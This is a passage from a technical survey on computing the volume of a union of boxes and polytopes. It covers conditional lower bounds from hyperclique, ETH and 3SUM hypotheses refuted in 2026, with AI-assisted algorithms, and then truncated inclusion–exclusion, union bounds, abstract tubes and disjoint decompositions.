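In 2022, Marvin Künnemann replaced graphs with 3-uniform hypergraphs, whose edges each join three vertices instead of two, to get stronger bounds for all algorithms. A hyperclique is a set of vertices in which every three form an edge, and matrix multiplication didn't seem to help find one. The 3-uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis was that finding a hyperclique of K vertices takes time n₀^{K−o(1)}, meaning that no algorithm improves on exhaustive search by a fixed power of n₀.

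Copying Chan's reduction directly gives a lower bound of n^{d/3}, which is only linear for d = 3. This is because excluding three vertices that don't form an edge takes a box restricted on three axes, every three axes can need n₀³ such boxes, and d axes hold only d vertices. Künnemann improved the bound by storing several vertices on one axis, as the digits of a number in base n₀.

For example, suppose we must choose one vertex from each of four groups so that every three form an edge. With d = 3, give each coordinate two digits:

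- the first axis stores the choices from groups 1 and 4
- the second axis stores the choices from groups 2 and 4
- the third axis stores the choices from groups 3 and 4

All numbers with the same first digit form an interval, so a box can fix the first digit and leave the second free, but not the reverse. To exclude a triple of vertices from groups 1, 2 and 3, a box fixes the first digit on every axis. To exclude a triple from groups 1, 2 and 4, it fixes both digits on the first axis and the first digit on the second. Either way it fixes three digits, so O(n₀³) boxes are enough. Another O(n₀³) boxes exclude the points at which the copies of the choice from group 4 disagree. If finding the hyperclique takes time n₀⁴ and the reduction makes about n₀³ boxes, then computing the volume of the union of n boxes takes time n^{4/3}.

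Gorbachev and Künnemann call such an arrangement a prefix covering design. If it stores K groups on d axes and every exclusion fixes at most α digits, the bound is n^{K/α}. Künnemann's designs for d = 3 have K = 3g and α = 2g + 1 for any whole number g. The exponent K/α is 30/21 ≈ 1.43 for g = 10 and 300/201 ≈ 1.49 for g = 100. It approaches 3/2 as g grows, which matches the exponent in the running time of Chan's algorithm.

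Gorbachev and Künnemann used SAT solvers to find prefix covering designs with exponent 40/21 for d = 4 and 40/18 for d = 5. For large d, their bound is about n^{d/3 + 2√d/9}. They also proved that no prefix covering design reaches exponent 2 for d = 4, so this method cannot show that Chan's algorithm is optimal in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Exponent of Chan's algorithm | Hyperclique bound, hypothesis now false | Clique bound with ω = 9/4 |
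|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.905 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.222 | 1.875 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.571 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.333 | 3 |

Fischer and Chan and colleagues refuted the hypothesis in November 2026, and *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) appeared in the same month. Fischer obtained his algorithm almost entirely from AI models. To find hypercliques of four vertices, it computes the sum

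Σ A_{xyz}·B_{xyw}·C_{xzw}·D_{yzw}

over all vertices x, y, z and w, where each factor is 1 if its three vertices form an edge and 0 otherwise. One can multiply A by B and C by D first, or B by C and D by A. Researchers had already proved that a whole class of algorithms that keep to one fixed order need time n₀⁴. Fischer's algorithm rewrites the sum as many smaller ones, some with a minus sign, and picks the cheaper order for each. This takes time O(n₀^{3.99999}), or O(n₀^{3.9583}) with the best known matrix multiplication.

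Every bound in the third column has therefore lost its basis, and Fischer lists Klee's measure problem among those affected. The reduction would turn a faster algorithm for boxes into a faster one for hypercliques, but it can't be used in reverse to compute volume faster. In three dimensions, n^{3/2} may still be optimal for all algorithms, but there is no longer a strong reason to think so.

How much the refutation weakens the lower bound depends on how much hyperclique algorithms will improve. If O(n₀^{3.9583}) were the best possible time for four vertices, and the time for larger hypercliques scaled accordingly, Künnemann's reduction would still give a lower bound of about n^{1.484} in three dimensions. Fischer thinks much larger improvements are likely, so that hypothesis would be a poor one to rely on.

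### How fast the exponent must grow with the dimension

Chan's reduction also makes it unlikely that any algorithm can compute the volume with an exponent of n that stays fixed as d grows. An algorithm that took time 2^d·n², for example, would be useful in 20 dimensions. The hypothesis FPT ≠ W[1], which plays a role similar to P ≠ NP in the study of such running times, is that no algorithm finds k-cliques in time F(k)·n₀^c, for any computable function F and constant c. The reduction turns a search for d-cliques into a union of at most d²·n₀² boxes in d dimensions, so an algorithm that computes the volume in time F(d)·n^c would refute the hypothesis.

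Finding the greatest depth of any point is hard in the same sense. Döring and Tennigkeit (2026) prove this in *Parameterized Hardness of Mixed 2-Sided Orthant Depth* for regions bounded only from below on one axis and only from above on another. Their reduction also starts from cliques and uses two dimensions for each clique vertex.

FPT ≠ W[1] has not been disproved, but it doesn't exclude running times such as n^{√d}, whose exponent grows more slowly than d. Bringmann and Friedrich cite Chan's result as excluding all such times, written n^{o(d)}, under FPT ≠ W[1]. The reduction from cliques needs a stronger assumption for that, and Gorbachev and Künnemann name the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^{cv}, up to factors polynomial in the length of the formula. 3-SAT is the problem of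 deciding whether a CNF formula with at most three variables per clause has a solution.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI released a subexponential algorithm in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic released another later that month in *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose listed author is its model Claude. Both algorithms also count the solutions. They have no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. But ETH concerns arbitrarily large inputs, so bounds that depend on it are no longer supported.

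Two other hypotheses can partly or fully replace ETH. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes how they relate to cliques. The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 is that no algorithm solves CNF formulas of length L in time 2^{L^{1−ε}}, for any constant ε between 0 and 1. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that this hypothesis remains plausible. The k × k Clique Hypothesis, which Szeider proposed after ETH was refuted, concerns a graph whose vertices form k rows of k. It is that no algorithm can find a clique with one vertex from each row in time 2^{o(k log k)}, which would make trying all k^k choices close to optimal.

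Chan's reduction carries both over to boxes. It uses one axis per row and produces fewer than k⁴ boxes in k dimensions. An algorithm that computes the volume of a union of n boxes in d dimensions in time n^{√d} would therefore solve this clique problem in time at most k^{4√k}, which is less than 2^{k^{0.6}} for large k. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no algorithm solves the problem that fast.

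| Hypothesis | Times it excludes for the volume | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FPT ≠ W[1] | F(d)·n^c for constant c | 2^d·n^{10} |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | n^{O(d^{1−ε})} for constant ε > 0 | n^{√d} |
| k × k Clique Hypothesis | F(d)·n^{o(d)} | n^{d/log d} |

The assumption in the last row rules out every algorithm that ETH used to rule out. It is also the least secure in the table, because researchers have had only weeks to test the hardness of the k × k problem as a separate hypothesis.

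### The area of a union of triangles

Triangles in the plane are harder to handle than rectangles because their sides can have any direction. A simple method takes O(n² log n) time by running Klee's scan, which takes O(n log n) time, on each of the 3n sides. Every other triangle meets a given side in at most one segment, so the scan can find the parts of the side that no other triangle covers. Those parts make up the boundary of the union, and the shoelace formula for polygons converts the boundary into an area.

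In 1995 Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars reduced 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a set of n numbers contains a solution to a + b = c, to computing the area of a union of triangles. Under the 3SUM Hypothesis, 3SUM takes n^{2−o(1)} time, so computing the area does too. This would explain why nobody had found an algorithm much faster than quadratic.

3SUM can be reduced to computing the area of a union of triangles. The reduction starts with points on three horizontal lines at heights 0, 1 and 2. The points (a, 0), (c, 1) and (b, 2) are collinear exactly when a + b = 2c, so finding three collinear points, one from each line, is a form of 3SUM. If each horizontal line becomes a wall with a small hole at every point, such a triple exists exactly when a straight line can pass through all three walls. A line x = s·y + t hits a piece of wall from p to q at height i if p ≤ s·i + t ≤ q, and these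 inequalities describe a strip in the plane with coordinates s and t. So a solution exists exactly when the strips leave part of a sufficiently large rectangle uncovered. For example, a = 1, c = 3 and b = 5 give the line x = 2y + 1, which leaves the point (2, 1) uncovered. The strips can be clipped to the rectangle and cut into triangles, which cover the rectangle if and only if their union has the same area as the rectangle.

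*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM Hypothesis in October with an O(n^{1.9992})-time algorithm. Claude discovered the method and verified the main results in the proof language Lean. The paper also refuted the hypothesis that finding shortest paths between all pairs of vertices in an n-vertex graph (APSP) takes n^{3−o(1)} time, with an O(n^{2.9995})-time algorithm. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (2026) followed the same month.

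Later in October, *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) restored the lost quadratic bound for triangles by using k walls instead of three. A line through all k walls corresponds to k equally spaced numbers, an arithmetic progression, and the rest of the reduction works as before. The bound relied on the k-AP Hypothesis, which states that for k ≥ 4, finding such a progression in a set of numbers from 1 to M takes time M^{2−o(1)}. It lasted until November, when Fischer's hyperclique algorithm refuted the hypothesis for every k.

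Therefore, neither hypothesis gives a quadratic lower bound for the area of a union of triangles. The Ω(n log n) bound for rectangles still applies, since every rectangle consists of two triangles. As with boxes, the reductions lead to the area problem, not from it, so they do not provide a faster algorithm for area. A weaker hypothesis could still imply an essentially quadratic bound. An algorithm for triangles in time O(n^{2−ε}) would find progressions of every fixed length k with the same saving ε, whereas Fischer's algorithm saves less and less as k grows. If no single ε works for all k, computing the area of a union of triangles still takes essentially quadratic time.

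The October results also affect two variants of the problem for boxes. In the first, boxes have weights, and the task is to find a point where the total weight is greatest. The lower bound of n^{d/2} assumed that finding cliques in weighted graphs requires exhaustive search, which is now false as well. In the second, boxes are added or removed one at a time, and the algorithm must keep the volume up to date. Dallant (2021), in *Conditional Lower Bounds for Dynamic Geometric Measure Problems*, proved bounds for several versions of this problem, some from 3SUM or APSP and others from a conjecture about multiplying a matrix by vectors that arrive one by one. The bounds from 3SUM and APSP are no longer supported. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute several variants of the matrix conjecture but don't list the original as refuted. In the plane, Chan's lower bound of Ω(√n) worst-case time per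 update still stands because it uses no hypothesis.

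## Inclusion–exclusion and its truncated forms

The algorithms for boxes cut up space, so their running time rises steeply with the dimension d. Inclusion–exclusion instead computes U from the volumes of the pieces' intersections. It works for pieces of any shape and has 2^n − 1 terms, regardless of d. Because this number grows so quickly with n, most research on the formula is about finding terms to leave out.

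### The formula and the cost of a term

Call the pieces P_1, …, P_n, and write |P| for the volume of a set P. Let S_j be the sum of the volumes of all intersections of j different pieces, so that S_1 = V. Then

U = S_1 − S_2 + S_3 − … + (−1)^{n+1}·S_n.

In the running example, A and B overlap in an area of 4, C overlaps each of them in an area of 2, and all three boxes share a square of area 1. This gives S_1 = 20, S_2 = 8 and S_3 = 1, so U = 20 − 8 + 1 = 13.

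Every non-empty set of pieces contributes one term:

| Pieces n | Terms 2^n − 1 | Time at a billion terms per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.07 × 10^9 | 1 second |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Each term is easy to compute for boxes because an intersection of boxes is again a box, which on each axis runs from the largest lower limit to the smallest upper limit. Adding one more box to an intersection takes time proportional to d, so the whole formula takes O(d·2^n) steps. This is faster than Chan's n^{d/2} when there are few boxes in many dimensions. For 30 boxes in 20 dimensions, d·2^n is about 2 × 10^10 and n^{d/2} is about 6 × 10^14. Similarly, Linial and Nisan (1990) observed in *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion* that inclusion–exclusion seemed to be the fastest method then known for counting the solutions of a DNF formula with fewer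 terms than variables.

For polytopes, each term is the volume of an intersection of j polytopes, which is itself a polytope with up to j·m inequalities, and computing that volume exactly is #P-hard. Approximate volumes are easier to compute, but subtraction magnifies their relative errors, as it does for DNF counts. If 30 polytopes of volume 1 nearly coincide, the formula has about 10^9 terms of size close to 1, which cancel to a total close to 1. Guaranteeing U within 1% then requires a relative error of about 10^−11 in each term, which is infeasible for a random-walk method whose running time grows like 1/ε².

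### Stopping after a few levels

The obvious way to save terms is to stop after the intersections of t pieces. The depth of a point determines the resulting error. A point at depth k lies in (k choose j) of the j-fold intersections, so S_j = Σ (k choose j)·r_k, where the sum runs over all depths k. After t levels, the sum has therefore counted each point at depth k

k − (k choose 2) + … + (−1)^{t+1}·(k choose t) = 1 − (−1)^t·(k−1 choose t)

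times. The equation follows from Pascal's rule, (k choose j) = (k−1 choose j) + (k−1 choose j−1), which splits each term in two. Neighbouring halves then cancel, leaving only the first and the last.

If t ≥ k, then (k−1 choose t) is zero and the sum counts the point exactly once, which proves the full formula. If t < k, the sum counts the point more than once when t is odd and less than once when t is even. So the partial sums satisfy the Bonferroni inequalities: they are upper bounds on U for odd t and lower bounds for even t.

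| Levels t | Counts at depths 1, 2 and 3 | Partial sum for A, B and C | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 20 | upper |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 12 | lower |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 13 | exact |

The bounds are good when deep points are rare. When they are common, stopping early can be useless. For ten copies of one box of volume 1, the partial sums are

10, −35, 85, −125, 127, −83, 37, −8, 2, 1.

All the lower bounds are negative, although the volume of any single piece shows that U ≥ 1. Among the upper bounds, 37 is worse than V = 10, and only the last two values in the list improve on V. The bound after nine of the ten levels is 2, still twice the true volume, and the tenth level gives the exact value 1. For 100 copies, the partial sums reach about 5 × 10^28.

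### Better bounds from single and pairwise volumes

The n single volumes and n(n − 1)/2 pairwise overlaps can give much better bounds than V and S_1 − S_2. For an upper bound, Hunter in 1976 and Worsley in 1982 subtracted only some of the overlaps. A spanning tree is a choice of n − 1 pairs that connects all the pieces without forming a loop. For every spanning tree T,

U ≤ V − Σ_{(i,j)∈T} |P_i ∩ P_j|.

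To see why, take a point at depth k. At most k − 1 of the tree's pairs join two of the k pieces that contain the point, since more would form a loop. The right-hand side therefore counts the point at least k − (k − 1) = 1 time. The tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest bound. In the example, this tree pairs A with B and one of them with C, which gives 20 − (4 + 2) = 14.

Kruskal's greedy algorithm always finds the best tree, so the bound takes only O(n² log n) time to compute once the overlaps are known. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017) mistakenly describe this tree as suboptimal in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*.

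The lower bound of Dawson and Sankoff (1967) needs only the totals S_1 and S_2. For every whole number r ≥ 1,

U ≥ 2·S_1/(r + 1) − 2·S_2/(r(r + 1)).

*Bounds on the Error Probability of Raptor Codes under Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2018) gives the bound in this form. The right-hand side counts a point at depth k 1 − (k − r)(k − r − 1)/(r(r + 1)) times. Since k and r are integers, the product (k − r)(k − r − 1) is never negative, so the count is at most 1. The bound is exact if every point of the union has depth r or r + 1. The best choice is r = 1 + ⌊2·S_2/S_1⌋. For A, B and C, r = 1, which gives the Bonferroni value of 12 again. For ten copies of a unit box, r = 10, and the bound is exactly 1.

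The two totals cannot reveal that some pieces overlap heavily while others don't overlap at all. Suppose there are ten copies of one unit box and ten more unit boxes that are disjoint from everything else. Then U = 11, but with S_1 = 20 and S_2 = 45 the Dawson–Sankoff bound is only 3.67. De Caen's bound handles this case by treating each piece separately:

U ≥ Σ_i |P_i|² / Σ_j |P_i ∩ P_j|, where the inner sum includes j = i.

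De Caen's inequality gives a lower bound on U, the volume of the union. Let the depth k(x) be the number of pieces that contain the point x. Then U is the sum, over all pieces, of the integral of 1/k(x) over the piece. The average depth in P_i is Σ_j |P_i ∩ P_j| / |P_i|, and the average of 1/k is at least 1 divided by the average of k, so U is at least Σ_i (|P_i|² / Σ_j |P_i ∩ P_j|). Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara sharpened this bound by using the fact that depths are whole numbers. Yang and colleagues show that the sharpened bound is at most 9/8 times de Caen's and never below the Dawson–Sankoff bound.

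| Bound | A, B and C (U = 13) | Ten copies (U = 1) | Ten copies and ten disjoint boxes (U = 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, upper | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Hunter–Worsley, upper | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Bonferroni, lower | 12 | −35 | −25 |
| Dawson–Sankoff, lower | 12 | 1 | 3.67 |
| De Caen, lower | 11.14 | 1 | 11 |
| Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara, lower | 12 | 1 | 11 |

For A, B and C, no method that uses only single and pairwise volumes can improve on the bounds 12 and 14. These volumes leave one unknown, the volume s of the triple intersection, and U = 12 + s. For arbitrary sets with these single and pairwise volumes, s can be anything from 0 to 2.

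With more pieces, the best possible bounds are the solutions of a linear program that Theodore Hailperin wrote down in 1965, with one unknown for each of the 2^n combinations of pieces that might contain a point. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, proved that finding either the smallest or the largest possible union is NP-hard, even if only the volumes of single pieces and pairs are given. Their proof for the smallest union starts from fractional graph colouring. For example, suppose five pieces of volume 1 are arranged in a circle, neighbours are disjoint, and nothing is known about the other overlaps. No point can lie in more than two pieces, so the union has volume at least 2.5, and suitable sets achieve this. Finding the corresponding minimum on large graphs is NP-hard.

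*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) proves that the Hunter–Worsley bound is the best possible when the domain has volume 1 and the overlap of every two sets has volume equal to the product of their volumes. It also gives a counterexample showing that the bound is not always the best possible for general overlaps.

### How many levels a good approximation needs

Suppose we know the volumes of all intersections of at most t pieces. Linial and Nisan showed that t must be about √n before these volumes determine the union well, and that about √n levels are also enough. Their estimate replaces the alternating signs of inclusion–exclusion with other coefficients:

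Û = c_1·S_1 + c_2·S_2 + … + c_t·S_t.

This sum counts a point at depth k exactly q(k) = Σ c_j·(k choose j) times. As a function of k, q is a polynomial of degree at most t with q(0) = 0. If q(k) is within D of 1 for every k from 1 to n, the estimate is within a factor 1 ± D of U. Truncated inclusion–exclusion uses the polynomial that equals 1 at k = 1, …, t, and beyond t it swings away quickly. It is better to spread the error evenly over all depths, and Chebyshev polynomials do this. The t-th Chebyshev polynomial T_t stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1] and grows very fast outside it. Linial and Nisan stretch that interval to cover the depths 1 to n, and scale the polynomial so that depth 0 gets the count 0. The resulting error is

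D = 1/|T_t((n + 1)/(n − 1))|, which is about 2e^{−2t/√n} once t is well above √n.

For three pieces and t = 2, the estimate is (6·S_1 − 4·S_2)/7, with D = 1/7. For A, B and C, this gives 88/7 ≈ 12.57, about 3% below the true area. For ten copies of a unit box and t = 3, the estimate is 1.27, while the Bonferroni sum at the same level is 85.

No estimate can do much better for arbitrary sets when t is small. For t up to about √n, there are two families whose intersections agree in volume up to level t but whose unions differ by a factor of order n/t². For t = 1, these can be n disjoint pieces and n coincident ones. Exactness requires every level. Consider two families of three sets:

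- In the first, each set has volume 1 to itself, and all three share a further volume of 1.
- In the second, each pair of sets shares a volume of 1, and there is nothing else.

In both families every set has volume 2 and every pair overlaps in a volume of 1. The first union has volume 4 and the second has volume 3. The estimate (6·S_1 − 4·S_2)/7 gives 24/7 ≈ 3.43 for both, an error of exactly one seventh of the true volume in each case.

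The reduction from n levels to √n is large, but it still leaves too many terms for most uses. With n = 100:

| Levels t | Guaranteed error D | Terms | Time at a billion terms per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 7.9 × 10^7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 10 | 26% | 1.9 × 10^13 | 5 hours |
| 20 | 3.6% | 7.1 × 10^20 | 22,000 years |

Errors in the intersection volumes also limit inclusion–exclusion. Suppose the domain has volume 1 and each intersection volume has an additive error of up to τ. Linial and Nisan showed that a good estimate of the union is possible if log(1/τ) is at least of order √n·log n. If log(1/τ) grows more slowly than √n, no good estimate is possible, even with the volumes of all 2^n − 1 intersections. For polytopes, whose volumes are estimated by random walks, the errors must therefore be exponentially small in √n.

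In 1996 Jeff Kahn, Linial and Alex Samorodnitsky found the best accuracy for every t, up to a logarithmic factor. *Computing the probability of intersection* (Barvinok, 2025) gives their additive error as e^{−Ω(t²/(n ln n))} for a domain of volume 1. This decreases much faster than Linial and Nisan's error once t is far above √n. For n = 10,000 and t = 5,000, the exponent is about −271, compared with about −100 for Linial and Nisan, ignoring constant factors.

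The same three researchers also found that DNF formulas are an exception to the √n threshold. For a formula in d variables, the solution counts of all ANDs of at most log₂ d + 1 terms determine the total number of solutions exactly. For 50 variables, that means at most six terms at a time, however many terms the formula has. The threshold is for arbitrary sets, and boxes are more restricted. For example, if every two of three boxes overlap, all three share some volume, so they can't form the second family above. But Barvinok notes that it is unclear how to compute the total from these counts, so the theorem doesn't provide an algorithm.

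Barvinok's method estimates the uncovered volume to within a relative error ε using only about ln(n/ε) levels of inclusion–exclusion, but each piece must restrict only a few coordinates, share coordinates with at most Δ other pieces, and be very small. For example, if each box restricts two coordinates and shares them with at most five others, it must fill less than 15^−6 (about 9 × 10^−8) of the domain, so covering a tenth of the domain takes more than a million boxes.

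### When terms vanish or cancel

If no point lies in more than k pieces, every intersection of more than k pieces has volume zero, and the formula ends after level k. An algorithm can find the remaining terms by adding one piece at a time to an intersection and stopping when it becomes empty, since adding more pieces will keep it empty. In the earlier example of 10,000 boxes in ten dimensions that form 1,000 separate groups of ten, at most 1,000 · 1,023 terms remain, or about a million. Computing them takes about 10^7 steps, compared with 10^8 for Chan's algorithm.

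Terms can also cancel when the depth is large. If P_1 ∩ P_3 lies inside P_2, then P_1 ∩ P_3 and P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ P_3 are the same set, and their volumes enter the formula with opposite signs. This happens with boxes that share a corner. If we extend C to the square C′ = [0,3] × [0,3], the union with A and B still has area 13, but now C′ contains A ∩ B. The formula shrinks from seven terms to five:

|A| + |B| + |C′| − |A ∩ C′| − |B ∩ C′| = 8 + 8 + 9 − 6 − 6 = 13.

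For n such rectangles in the plane, one can discard those that lie inside another and sort the rest by width. Only the overlaps between neighbours are then needed, so 2n − 1 terms suffice.

Daniel Naiman and Henry Wynn developed a general condition for such shortcuts, the abstract tube. Choose a collection K of sets of pieces such that every non-empty subset of a set in K is also in K. For a point x of the union, keep only the sets in K whose pieces all contain x. Draw each piece as a vertex, each pair as an edge, each triple as a filled triangle, and so on. K is an abstract tube if, for every x, the resulting shape is contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point. The inclusion–exclusion formula restricted to K counts x as many times as

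vertices − edges + triangles − …,

which is the Euler characteristic of the shape and equals 1 for every contractible shape. The restricted formula is therefore exact. Naiman and Wynn (2001), in *Improved Inclusion-Exclusion Inequalities for Simplex and Orthant Arrangements*, add that stopping it early gives bounds at least as sharp as Bonferroni's.

The Hunter–Worsley bound uses the same idea, with a tree as K. It is exact if, for every point, the pieces containing that point form a connected part of the tree. In the original example, the tree joins B to A and A to C, so this condition fails at points in B and C but not in A. These points cover an area of 1, which the bound of 14 counts twice.

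Small abstract tubes exist for several kinds of shapes:

- For balls in d dimensions, intersections of at most d + 1 balls are enough, as Naiman and Wynn (1992) proved in *Inclusion-Exclusion-Bonferroni Identities and Inequalities for Discrete Tube-Like Problems via Euler Characteristics*. A hundred balls in three dimensions need at most 4.1 million terms instead of 10^30.
- For boxes that share a corner, Naiman and Wynn's 2001 construction keeps a set of boxes only if their exposed boundaries meet in a common point. If no two boxes have the same upper limit on any axis, each such set has at most d boxes.
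- For the half-spaces outside a polytope's facets, intersections of at most d are enough, according to Naiman and Wynn (1997), in *Abstract tubes, improved inclusion-exclusion identities and inequalities and importance sampling*.

The half-space formula measures one polytope through its complement, which is useful for probability distributions because a half-space then has finite measure. *Abstract tubes associated with perturbed polyhedra* (Kuriki, Miwa and Hayter, 2011) uses linear programming to build the tube and computes the probability that a normally distributed point falls in the polytope. None of these constructions covers a union of arbitrary polytopes.

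*Simplifying inclusion-exclusion formulas* (Goaoc, Matoušek and colleagues, 2012) proves a bound on the number of terms needed for any n sets. The bound depends on M, the number of non-empty regions in their Venn diagram, where a region consists of all points that lie in the same sets. A formula with at most M terms always exists, but its coefficients can be as large as about 4^{n/5}. For n = 100 that is about 10^12, so tiny errors in the volumes would ruin the result. A formula whose coefficients are all 1 or −1 also exists, with M^{O(log² n)} terms.

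To find one, their algorithm puts the pieces in a random order and marks, for each region, the first piece that contains it. It keeps a set of pieces if, for every non-empty subset, some region lies in all the subset's pieces and has one of them as its marked piece. For the intervals [0,3], [1,4] and [2,5], taking them from left to right leaves all seven terms, while putting the middle interval first leaves five. Putting it last leaves three, because the other two intervals already cover it, and the length of the union is then 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The algorithm tries new orders until the largest set it keeps is small enough.

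The guarantee is weak for moderate n. With 1,000 pieces and 1,000 regions, it only restricts the formula to sets of fewer than 266 pieces, and with 100 pieces and 1,000 regions it excludes no sets. The algorithm also needs a list of the non-empty regions. These are disjoint, so if their volumes are known, adding them gives the volume of the union without the formula. The formula helps when intersections are easier to measure than the regions, as they can be for polytopes, whose intersections are convex while the regions often aren't.

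For some families, the full inclusion–exclusion formula cannot be shortened. All seven regions of A, B and C are non-empty, and a formula that holds for every way of measuring them must count each region exactly once. To count the regions in a single box once, the coefficients of |A|, |B| and |C| must be 1. The pairwise coefficients must then be −1 to count the regions in exactly two boxes once, and the last coefficient must be 1 to count the region in all three once, so the only such formula is the full one with seven terms.

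## Cutting overlapping polytopes into disjoint pieces

An alternative to subtracting the overlaps by inclusion–exclusion is to replace the polytopes with disjoint pieces that have the same union, so that V = U and a plain sum is correct. A ReLU network's activation regions are already disjoint, but an algorithm has to cut up an arbitrary list of polytopes. In a fixed dimension, the number of pieces stays polynomial. If the dimension grows with the input, some very simple unions of boxes need exponentially many disjoint boxes.

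### Subtracting one polytope from another

Suppose m inequalities c_1·x ≤ b_1, …, c_m·x ≤ b_m define a polytope Q. To subtract Q from a polytope P, make one piece for each inequality:

R_j = the points of P that satisfy inequalities 1 to j − 1 and break inequality j.

A point of P outside Q violates at least one of Q's inequalities, and it belongs to the piece R_j if the jth inequality is the first one it violates. The pieces therefore cover the part of P outside Q without overlapping. Violating c·x ≤ b means satisfying c·x > b, which is also a linear inequality, so each R_j is a polytope except for missing boundary points, which have zero volume.

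There are at most m pieces, and an inequality that holds everywhere in P produces no piece. If P and Q are boxes, the pieces are also boxes, and there are at most 2d of them. For example, cutting a small cube out of the middle of a larger one in three dimensions needs all six pieces.

For a union, keep P_1 whole and subtract from each later polytope all the ones before it. With A = [0,4] × [0,2], B = [0,2] × [0,4] and C = [1,3] × [1,3], this goes as follows:

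- A stays whole, with area 8.
- Points of B can break only one of A's inequalities, y ≤ 2. This leaves [0,2] × [2,4], with area 4.
- Subtracting A from C leaves [1,3] × [2,3]. Points of this rectangle can break only one of B's inequalities, x ≤ 2, so subtracting B leaves [2,3] × [2,3], with area 1.

The union has area 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. The order affects the number of pieces but not the total area. If C comes first, its sides cut the rest of A into three pieces, and the part of B outside A and C takes two more. That makes six rectangles instead of three, with total area 4 + (2 + 2 + 2) + (2 + 1) = 13.

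### Many polytopes in turn

Each subtraction can cut every existing piece into up to m new ones, so m^k is an upper bound on the number of pieces after k subtractions. For 50 polytopes with 20 facets each, this bound is about 10^65. The actual number is much smaller in low dimensions, because most of the combinations of inequalities that would define these pieces have no solution.

We can bound the number of pieces by extending every facet of every polytope to a full hyperplane. The nm hyperplanes divide space into cells, and this division is called their arrangement. The sides of every piece the algorithm produces lie on these hyperplanes, so each piece consists of whole cells. Since the pieces are disjoint, there can't be more pieces than cells.

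The number of cells follows from adding the hyperplanes one at a time. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into parts, and each part splits one cell in two. Those parts are themselves the cells of an arrangement in d − 1 dimensions, and working through this recursion gives Buck's formula of 1943: M hyperplanes in d dimensions make at most

(M choose 0) + (M choose 1) + … + (M choose d)

cells. Three lines in the plane, for example, make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For fixed d and large M, the bound is about M^d/d!.

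| Dimension d | Cells for 50 polytopes with 20 facets each, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 500,501 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^8 |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10^23 |

Baotić (2009), in *Polytopic Computations in Constrained Optimal Control*, applies this bound to an algorithm that subtracts a list of polytopes from a single one. It works recursively, subtracting the first polytope on the list, then the second from each piece that remains, and so on. Before continuing with a piece, it solves a linear program to check that the piece isn't empty. A linear program maximizes a linear function under linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time. One version finds the largest ball that fits in the piece:

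maximize r subject to c_i·x + |c_i|·r ≤ b_i for every inequality i of the piece,

where |c_i| is the length of the vector c_i. If the maximum is positive, the piece has positive volume. If it is zero, the piece is flat and can be dropped, and if it is negative, there are no points at all. For boxes, comparing the lower and upper limits on each axis does the same job.

These tests keep the algorithm polynomial in fixed dimension. It continues only from non-empty pieces, testing at most m candidates for each, instead of carrying all m^k combinations to the end. This takes O((nm)^{d+1}/d!) linear programs in total. Skipping any polytope that a piece doesn't meet reduces the work further, as does deleting in advance the inequalities that hold throughout the polytope being cut.

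Baotić calls the bound very conservative in practice. In one test, random hyperplanes cut a cube into as many as 500 polytopes, and a version of the algorithm checked that they covered the cube. In every dimension from 2 to 12, the running time grew roughly with the square of the number of polytopes, whereas the exponent in the bound rises with the dimension. But the polytopes in that test didn't overlap, so the result is little evidence of how the algorithm performs on lists with heavy overlap.

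### Exact volume in fixed dimension

Each disjoint piece is a polytope with at most nm inequalities. For fixed d, the exact volume of each piece, and therefore of any union of polytopes, can be computed in polynomial time. For n triangles in the plane, the arrangement has at most about 4.5n² cells, so the number of pieces is at most quadratic in n, consistent with the O(n² log n) method for computing the area of their union.

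One can also list the cells of the arrangement directly, without subtractions. Each cell lies on one side of each hyperplane, so a vector of plus and minus signs identifies it and determines which polytopes contain it. Adding the volumes of the cells that lie in at least one polytope gives U, and adding them separately for each number of containing polytopes gives the whole depth distribution. *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ_∞-Contractions* (2026) uses the same two steps, listing an arrangement of n hyperplanes in n^{O(d)} time and computing the exact volume of a polytope in N^{O(d)} time, where N is the length of its description. It notes that the number of digits in an exact volume could in theory be exponential in d.

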